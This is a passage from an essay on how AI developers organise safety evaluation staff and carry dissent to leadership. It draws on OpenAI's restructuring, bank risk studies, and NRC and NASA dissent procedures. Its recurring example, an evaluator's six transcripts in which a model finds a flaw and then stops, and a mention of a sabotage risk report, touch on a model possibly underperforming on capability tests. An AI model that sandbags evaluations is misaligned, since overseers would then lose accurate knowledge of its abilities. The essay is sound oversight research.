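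An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, and apologised for its original story.

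Nobody disputes that senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro would now concentrate on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian account of the Financial Times story, so he may be one of the leaders the company meant. The two accounts disagree mainly over whether these people still form a team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

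Whether a group is called a team matters less than whether someone combines the evidence. A cyber evaluator might find that a model can break into a laboratory's network, while a biology evaluator finds that it can interpret the stolen data. Each result could fall below its own threshold even though the combination is dangerous. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the evidence. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does, but she also runs the rest of safety, whereas a head of preparedness had only this job.

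OpenAI could settle most of the dispute over whether the team survives by publishing who writes the combined assessment of a new model and whether the subject leaders meet to discuss it. The company has a good case if the leaders share a budget, a weekly meeting and one report. If each of them takes results separately to a different product group, the Financial Times was right in substance.

### What has happened since

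When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its researchers had the kind of influence Chen said integration would bring, although leadership was already unusually alarmed. In November, OpenAI described the decision as part of "pacing" its development and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow releases.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in October after more than three years. He argued in The Atlantic that the company fixes problems only once they appear. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. He wants AI companies to bring in safety experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. A new reporting line would not fix the problem he describes,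 because staff who spend every week on the next launch have no time to question how the company launches models.

### Other developers

Other AI developers also combine safety with research. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer. A chief science officer understands the evidence and can see it without anyone's permission, but he is also checking work he helps to lead, so the post has little structural independence.

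*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah et al., 2024) describes the company's safety teams. Shah's team, which studied risks from future systems, belonged to a larger organisation under Anca Dragan that also included Gemini Safety, which trained the company's current models to behave safely. A researcher in that organisation could compare a theory about future models with problems in a real product, and would share a senior manager with people who had to get that product ready.

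Meta moved staff closer to its products earlier than OpenAI did. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and transferred most of its members to the generative AI group. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI. xAI's draft safety framework of February 2025 proposed an arrangement closer to OpenAI's present one, with a "risk owner" for each area, such as cyber or loss of control. Job titles and organisation charts don't show who decides on bonuses, which may matter more to an evaluator than her department's name.

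### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. People in the first line take risks and control them in their daily work. The second line advises them, sets standards and challenges their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It is independent of management and reports to the board.

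At an AI developer, the first line would be the team that trains and ships a model, which would have to run the required tests and fix any problems they reveal. A safety unit in the second line would decide how many attempts an adequate test needs and follow up on the evaluator's six suspicious transcripts. Some months later, an internal auditor might pick twenty releases and check whether evaluators had the time they were entitled to under the rules and whether their doubts reached the executives. Even an auditor who couldn't recognise a suspicious transcript could notice that someone had deleted every mention of one.

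Safety staff can belong in different lines. An alignment researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is helping to build it, so she is in the first line. A colleague who tests whether the model reliably refuses them is in the second. OpenAI's merger put both kinds of work under Glaese. Under the Institute's model, companies may blend the first two lines, which makes sense when the same scarce experts have to do both jobs. But the third line then has more to do, because fewer people outside the project are checking it.

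Many developers seem to have weak independent oversight, judging by their low scores for internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. OpenAI, however, has a board committee that is independent of management, the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman and several employees, among them the heads of preparedness and security. In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the changed committee as an independent committee of the board.

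The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, and Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had delayed some models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job of oversight. But the committee's members are part-time directors and can't do the work of an audit department. If management reports that the evaluators had enough time, the directors need someone who can ask the evaluators whether that is true.

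In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Schuett proposed that AI companies apply the three lines model, mainly to close gaps in who is responsible for which risk. He argued more fully for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He said auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give the board more accurate information, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He conceded that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice.

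The last of these limits is the most serious at an AI developer. An auditor can easily check that a team made 400 attempts to draw out a dangerous ability, but judging whether the team tried hard enough takes a skill few people have, and most of them already work in the teams under audit. A company could lend the auditors an experienced evaluator from another project for a few weeks, but it would have to accept the disruption to that project.

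### What bank studies show about reporting lines

The best-known evidence that the position of risk staff matters comes from banks in the financial crisis. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong risk management was at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. The index covers whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

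Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk here means shareholders' average loss on the worst days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next. The index includes pay as a rough sign of standing. A risk officer who earns a tenth of what the head of trading earns will probably find it harder to contradict him.

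*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared US banks' stock returns and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did significantly better, mostly by losing less, than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as how many directors were independent, did not predict better results, and some were associated with worse ones. This suggests that independent directors help little unless someone brings them information about risk.

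Neither study proves that the reporting line made the banks safer. Cautious directors may appoint a powerful risk officer and also keep the bank out of dubious mortgages, in which case the bank would do well in a crisis whatever the officer did. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the index a year early, which rules out the possibility that this year's losses caused this year's appointment, but a cautious culture could still explain both. The studies could also understate how useful strong risk officers are, since a bank with a dangerous business has more reason to hire one.

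*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, using more than 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank between 2008 and 2011. Applications that scored on the risky side of a cut-off needed the risk managers' approval. The bank moved the cut-off during the period, so Berg could compare nearly identical applications that did and did not go to the risk managers. Their involvement reduced the default rate by more than half.

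Berg's study is strong evidence that a second review from outside sales can improve decisions. But the risk managers in the study could refuse a loan, so the result reflects independence combined with the power to decide. An independent safety unit that can only advise might achieve much less.

Banks resemble AI developers in that the people who bring in revenue tend to have more prestige than those who check them, and outsiders suffer much of the harm from a disaster. But the differences are large. A bank has records of many thousands of loans and knows roughly how often borrowers default, while an AI developer has almost no record of catastrophes. Its safety staff depend more on judgement and on what colleagues tell them, so being distant from those colleagues probably hinders them more than it would a mortgage reviewer. Supervisors also inspect banks' risk departments and can demand changes.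 The bank studies mostly measure outcomes for loans and shareholders, so they would miss harm to strangers that cost the bank nothing.

### Does independence cost information, and closeness candour?

Approvers at the Argentine bank gave more weight to the impressions of loan officers in their own branch, which gives some support to the claim about information. But the comparison does not suggest that an approver and a loan officer need to share a boss. An evaluator could sit beside the researchers, read their chat and go to their meetings while someone other than their manager sets her pay.

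An evaluator's independence can still make researchers less open with her. They may stop talking when she arrives if they know that her notes go to another department. They may be less wary once they have seen her fix several small problems without reporting anyone. Their openness therefore depends partly on how she uses her position, and on whether the company holds every early doubt against the team.

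If closeness to a team makes safety staff less candid, managers are only part of the reason, because people also keep quiet for fear of damaging relationships. A safety manager outside the team can protect an evaluator's bonus, but cannot stop her colleagues from resenting her after she delays their launch. The split placement would therefore remove some of the pressure but leave much of it. Moving staff to another team every year or two would weaken these loyalties, but each move would also waste knowledge of how a particular team works.

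A separate safety unit may not be candid, because its head may want to keep the chief executive happy. Safety staff who sit close to the work can also lack good information. At NASA, engineers rather than the official safety staff saw the danger to *Columbia*.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two losses combine. Suppose a separate unit learns of 50% of serious problems in time and reports 90% of those, while embedded staff learn of 90% and report 50%. Leadership hears of 45% in either case. If staff in a split placement learn of 80% and report 70%, leadership hears of 56%. But if the split is badly run, so that colleagues distrust the evaluator and her distant manager fails to protect her, both figures might fall to 60%, and leadership would hear of only 36%.

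A company can also embed safety staff in teams and keep a separate safety unit. If each group independently caught 45% of serious problems, leadership would hear about nearly 70%. The true figure would be lower, because a problem that is hard to see from inside a team is often hard to see from outside too, but it would still be higher than 45% unless both groups caught exactly the same problems.

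The split placement looks best for dangerous-capability evaluators, because they need to know how researchers trained the model and also be able to say that it isn't ready. Alignment researchers who change the model's training belong in the research teams, as long as someone else tests whether their changes worked. A large developer can also afford a small separate unit to combine results from different teams and handle cases where an embedded evaluator would rather not be the one to object.

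OpenAI could do much of this without undoing its merger. Jain's subject leaders could assess the evaluators who work in the research teams, and the board's Safety and Security Committee could approve the head of safety's pay and any dismissal. Glaese would still coordinate the work, which was Chen's reason for the merger, but neither she nor a product manager could end the career of someone who told the committee that a model needed another month.

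## Procedures that carry disagreement to the top

An evaluator whose bonus is safe still needs a way to tell leadership that a model needs another month. She can message an executive, who may not answer, or ask her manager to raise it in a paper, where he may soften it. Some organisations also let employees state a disagreement in their own words and require a senior person to answer it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had such a procedure since about 1976. A historical summary from the NRC suggests that the procedure began because some staff had taken technical concerns to the public. Staff now have two formal procedures. They can use non-concurrence to object to a draft document, and a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) to object to a position the agency has already adopted. Under an open-door policy, any employee can also ask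 to see any manager, including the Chairman.

### Non-concurrence: objecting to a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, the staff responsible for its contents sign to show that they agree. Someone who disagrees can refuse to sign and ask for a written answer. The rules in NRC (2020) work like this:

1. The employee first discusses the problem informally, unless something prevents it.
2. She tells her supervisor and the person who will sign the document that she means to object. She normally has five business days to submit a form with her reasons and a proposed alternative.
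3. Her supervisor reads the form, comments on it and signs it.
4. A senior executive above the document's signer takes charge. If that executive is also her immediate supervisor, the job passes to the next one up.
5. A coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her, then writes an evaluation that an independent reader could follow.
6. The form goes back to everyone who has to sign the document, and those who have already signed may withdraw their agreement.
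7. The executive signs the form, and the agency can then issue the document.

Employees who write, contribute to, review or sign a document can use this process. Other employees need management's permission, and contractors cannot use it. The process has no fixed time limit, but managers should adjust the document's schedule if necessary and may not hold the objector responsible for any delay. In rare cases the signer can issue the document early, after consulting the director of the office that runs the process.

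If the executive rejects her objection, she still has to do her assigned work on the document. But her form stays on file, and if the document goes to the agency's top official or the commissioners, the form goes with it. The signer can choose whether to mention the objection in the document itself. In one NRC staff paper about changes to reactor inspections, for example, staff told the commissioners that they had considered an alternative view.

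Sending the form round again would be particularly useful at an AI developer. In the earlier example, the evaluator's doubt about six transcripts disappeared as one summary replaced another. With a non-concurrence form, everyone who had to approve the release would read her doubt in her own words, next to the claim that the model was below the threshold.

Under the NRC's rules, an employee who disagrees with a document but would rather not argue can also ask to have her name taken off it without filing a form. Her supervisor must then tell the signers about her disagreement, because they might otherwise think her name was left off by mistake.

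### Differing Professional Opinions: objecting to a decision

A DPO is slower, and its reviewers are more independent. Under NRC (2023), both employees and contractors can file one. The submitter describes the disputed position, the likely consequences of keeping it and some alternatives, and rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

A programme manager screens the form and may try to settle the matter in a meeting. If that fails, a senior official appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from the submitter's list if she provided names. No panel member should have authority over her, and the panel may not consider her motives or qualifications.

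The NRC's targets are 10 business days for screening, 10 for attempting a settlement, 10 for appointing the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the official's decision. The total is 135 business days, or about six months. The official does not have to follow the panel's advice but must explain the decision in writing.

An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director, whose target is to decide within another 77. The whole process could therefore take 227 business days, more than ten months, even if everyone meets their targets. The appeal decision is final within the programme, but the employee can still take a safety concern to the agency's Inspector General or to Congress.

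A submitter who wants to hide her identity can ask a manager to file for her and pass messages back and forth. Fully anonymous submissions go to other offices because the programme does not accept them. A panel would find it hard to agree a summary of the issues with someone it could not contact.

A case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows why timing matters. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator unavailable. The NRC approved the owner's requests to extend this to 21 days and later 62, and NRC staff filed DPOs against the approvals. On the 2023 timetable, even a DPO filed on the first day of a 62-day extension would be answered about four months after the extension ended. The rules let senior officials act sooner if there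 seems to be an immediate danger.

A DPO therefore works better for challenging a standing rule than a particular launch. An evaluator at an AI developer could use something similar to challenge a scoring rule that counts every unexplained stop as a failure. If she objects to a release scheduled for next Friday, she needs something more like non-concurrence.

### Whether NRC staff trust the procedures

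Few people use either procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn. Twelve of the filers still worked at the agency, and nine of them answered a survey. All nine said management had heard their views. Eight thought the panel was knowledgeable and independent, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award.

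These are good results, but the survey excluded people who had left the agency, and they may have had worse experiences. The figures also don't show how often a DPO changed the agency's position.

The wider workforce was less confident. In an agency-wide survey, only 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file a DPO, but 18% worried that filing could affect their career development and 46% were unsure, leaving about a third who seemed confident that it was safe.

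Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported a much worse result for non-concurrence. In an internal survey, 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting formally. The office that ran the survey sends such questions only to people who have filed objections, so the 75% may represent only a few employees.

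*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) gives an extreme example of the same problem. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 100% of respondents reported negative consequences, but Lochbaum acknowledges that there might have been only one respondent. He wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC.

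He also cites better evidence, a 2015 survey of the whole workforce. In it, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Yet the NRC's study of reprisals found only about five apparent reports of reprisal in three years. A few cases may frighten many people who hear about them, and most bad treatment, such as a manager becoming colder, may never lead to a report.

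The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended clearer deadlines and a way to tell objectors how their case was going, and later rules address both. After the reprisal study, the NRC planned to consider a new route for allegations of retaliation, and by 2023 it had a written policy on such allegations.

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed both procedures for the NRC and collected more than 400 concerns. People who filed objections worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while those who decided on the objections worried mostly about how much staff time the procedures took. The same split is likely at an AI developer. If the developer asks only its executives how to improve a dissent procedure, they will probably suggest shortening it.

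According to Harrison, the two failures that matter most are good objections that employees never file and good objections that reviewers wrongly reject. The number of cases doesn't show how often either happens, since it may rise because staff trust the procedure more or because the agency is making worse decisions.

### Making dissent faster

The NRC sped up both procedures in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for DPOs fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff assigned to a case now work only on that case until they finish it, instead of adding it to their normal jobs.

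A law and an executive order had pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) towards faster licensing. Mike King, its executive director for operations, said staff used its procedures for raising disagreement about ten times a year or fewer, often over issues that were "not all that safety significant". Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended handling differing professional opinions (DPOs) faster, finding ways to settle them without escalation, and scaling responses to each issue's safety significance.

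In two trials, the NRC completed non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days. That is encouraging for AI developers, which could rarely wait 59 days, but two cases are too few to tell whether the reviews were as thorough as before.

The new process also starts by ranking each objection by safety significance, which determines how much effort the agency puts into it. This works well when everyone agrees on what is at stake. But nobody can tell what the evaluator's six transcripts mean until someone investigates, so a screener could easily rank them low. It would be safer to rank a doubt like hers by how serious the problem would be if she were right, and to ask how much work it would take to check.

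### NASA's technical authority

After the loss of *Columbia*, the accident investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and all waivers of them, so that managers under schedule pressure could not grant themselves exceptions. NASA gave some of its engineers and safety officers its own version of this authority, which now covers engineering, safety, and health. They work with a project every day, but the project does not fund them, and they report through a separate chain of command to the head of the agency. This is much like the split placement for safety staff at an AI developer.

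NASA also has a formal dissent path. A person can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides write one document together if there is time. It sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of both project management and technical authority, and keeps moving up until the disagreement is resolved. The Administrator, who heads NASA, hears the final appeal. The project manager may go ahead at his own risk in the meantime, but he has to inform the level above.

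The joint document is worth copying. If the evaluator and the product lead both had to sign a statement that the model found the flaw in six failed attempts and then stopped, the executive could spend the meeting deciding what to do about it. But a hurried product lead could cause delays by quibbling over the wording, so a company would need a rule that each side writes its own statement if they can't agree within a day.

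NASA's record since then is mixed. In 2006 its chief engineer and head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because they were worried about foam coming off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. They did not take the objection further because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* came back safely. The procedure worked, in that the objection reached the person in charge and he took responsibility for rejecting it. The safe landing does not show that he was right, just as earlier safe landings had not shown that foam was harmless.

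In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, partly because its experts could not agree that the capsule was safe enough. But NASA's investigation of the flight, published in 2026, criticised leadership and culture as well as the hardware. A good procedure for raising disagreement evidently does not prevent poor decisions earlier in a project.

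There is little systematic evidence either way. Harrison's comparison found that NASA measured its process for differing views only through questions in its safety culture surveys and, unlike the NRC, did not track case numbers and times.

### What AI developers have

The AI developers' procedures are known only from the companies' own descriptions, which give no figures on use or results.

Anthropic's procedures come closest to non-concurrence. For a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, the company had its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in its safety arguments, write a separate review, and it published that review too. Employees' comments on a Risk Report now go to leadership with the report, so an evaluator's objection could arrive in her own words. The published rules are less clear about whether anyone has to answer it.

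Anthropic also has a process for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, staff could report a possible breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate their reports, and correct any breach it confirmed. Staff could take reports about the officer's own conduct to a director, and the officer had to update the board on substantial cases. The policy did not set a deadline for a response or describe how staff could appeal if the officer rejected their report.

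OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees report violations, or concerns about how the company carries out the framework, through a general policy on raising concerns. It also lets them request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An evaluator could use that summary to check whether her caveat was included and, if it wasn't, object to the omission.

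Microsoft's framework refers employees to the company's existing channels for concerns, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework does not describe a procedure for employees who disagree with its review councils.

These channels mostly deal with broken rules. Someone who thinks a team followed every rule but still reached the wrong conclusion has no breach to report. The anonymous process that California's SB 53 requires is similarly limited to violations and catastrophic dangers. Apart from Anthropic's internal reviews, none of the published procedures guarantees that an ordinary technical disagreement will reach the executives before a release.

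### Lighter devices

A company can do several simpler things without a panel or a form.

In a skip-level meeting, an employee talks to her manager's manager, which can cause trouble for her if her own manager finds out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* quotes an account of a focus group in which Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff described using the agency's open-door policy to talk to a senior manager about problems with their own supervisor. In every case they described, the supervisor learned of the meeting and promptly confronted the employee.

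Regular meetings with everyone avoid part of this problem. If an executive meets each of his eight evaluators every month, a supervisor learns nothing from seeing one of them go in. The executive also learns how each evaluator talks about ordinary problems, which helps him notice when something is different. He still has to keep private the names of those who raise concerns, and eight half-hour meetings take four hours a month.

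A director who holds open hours can hear about matters that management would rather keep from the board. The employee who told an OpenAI director about the GPT-4 test in India had to catch the director after a meeting, and published hours would have given every employee the same chance to speak to a director. But a part-time director may not know whether an odd transcript matters, so open hours are better for reporting a skipped review than for discussing a puzzling test result. There seems to be no study of how well open hours work.

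A minority view is a short statement of disagreement attached to the memo that asks executives to approve a release. Under a related rule at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an official who decides against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why, according to Harrison. The FDA also attributed better survey results to making differing opinions much more visible, although other changes might have contributed.

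An ombudsperson listens in confidence, explains the options and tries to settle disputes, but has no power to decide them. Harrison found that NASA, the FDA and the drug company Pfizer each had one, and recommended that the NRC use one or find similar skills elsewhere. He expected this to help more than any other change, because many of the complaints were about how people had treated each other. He based that prediction on interviews, not measurements. An ombudsperson could tell an AI developer's executives that three evaluators had separately complained about short deadlines, without naming any of them. But because the company pays the ombudsperson, staff may doubt the promise of confidentiality until they have seen it tested.

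In *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline. Employees of AI developers could call it in confidence when something worried them but they weren't ready to become whistleblowers. Volunteers who understood AI would help them work out how serious the concern was. This would suit an evaluator who had an early doubt about six transcripts and nobody at work to ask. But she could not describe the transcripts in useful detail without revealing confidential information, and OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang would make many employees hesitate to call anyone outside. An internal hotline staffed by evaluators from other projects would avoid the confidentiality problem, but callers might recognise the colleague who answered.

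### One doubt by three routes

Suppose the release is ten working days away, and the evaluator needs two days to repeat the six attempts with different instructions. She could raise her disagreement in a skip-level meeting, attach a minority view to the release memo, or file a non-concurrence.

If she has a skip-level meeting every four weeks, the next one has a 50% chance of falling before the release. If it does, the executive could order the repeat that afternoon. Otherwise, she has to ask for a special meeting, and her supervisor will know from the request that something is wrong.

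A safety staff member can write a minority view in an hour or two. She writes half a page on what she saw, what would settle the question and how long that would take, and attaches the transcripts. The executives must have the page in front of them when they approve the release, but they can approve it without replying.

A non-concurrence requires someone senior to reply before the release. At the speed of the NRC's two trials, the process would finish more than two days before the planned release. At the older average of 59 business days, it would delay the release by nearly ten weeks, and the company would be tempted to sign off before the process was complete.

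| | Skip-level meeting | Minority view | Non-concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the release | None, if the repeat starts in time | None, unless executives ask for the repeat late | None at 7.5 days, 49 working days at 59 |
| Record | Only if someone makes a note | Her own words, in the release file | Her objection, her supervisor's comments and the answer |
| Protection | Depends on the executive's discretion | Weak, because readers see her name | A written ban on reprisal, but everyone involved knows who she is |
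| Burden | Half an hour for two people | An hour or two for her, a few minutes for each reader | Perhaps five working days in total, shared among several people |

For a safety staff member who objects to a release, a minority view is probably the best place to start. It leaves a record, reaches all the decision makers and takes little effort. If they approve the release without addressing her objection, she can still file a non-concurrence, as long as the memo reaches them several days before the launch. If her real complaint is that her manager set an impossible deadline, a skip-level meeting is better, because she may not want to put that on file.

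Staff time also limits how often each procedure can be used. In the earlier example, safety staff raised 230 worries in a year. At five working days each, sending them all through non-concurrence would take 1,150 days, or about five people working full time for the year. Writing a minority view for each, at two hours apiece, would take less than 60 days. The five days and two hours are guesses, but they suggest that a company should keep non-concurrence for the few disagreements that a quicker procedure has failed to settle.

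### Does a procedure make informal contact formal?

Some people will object that these procedures destroy the frankness they are meant to preserve. Staff speak openly in informal conversations because nobody is recording what they say. If every doubt is logged, they will choose their words as carefully as they do in a report, and executives will answer guardedly.

The objection holds for any procedure that records the first conversation. The NRC avoids this problem. Under its rules, staff are expected to discuss disagreements informally first, with no time limit, tracking or written record. The formal procedure begins only if that discussion doesn't resolve the disagreement and the employee decides to pursue it.

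The right to file may also improve informal discussion. A manager who knows that an evaluator can take her objection to his boss has a reason to take it seriously while the problem is still easy to fix. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and has about ten formal cases, which could mean that its staff settle nearly everything by talking or that they are afraid to file. Harrison noted that nobody can measure how many disagreements end in ordinary discussion, so the low number of cases doesn't show which explanation is right.

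A drawback of requiring a conversation with the supervisor first is that the supervisor learns who might object. The NRC allows exceptions if something prevented the discussion, and an AI developer should state that its exceptions cover cases where the supervisor is part of the problem.

Trying to settle a formal case informally also carries a risk, because an employee who meets with the senior official who will decide her case may feel pressed to withdraw it. Under the NRC's rules, if the employee and management reach a settlement before the agency accepts a DPO, management must e-mail the agreed terms to her and the programme's office. The e-mail leaves out what was said in the meeting, so both sides can still speak freely there, but it gives the employee proof of what management promised.
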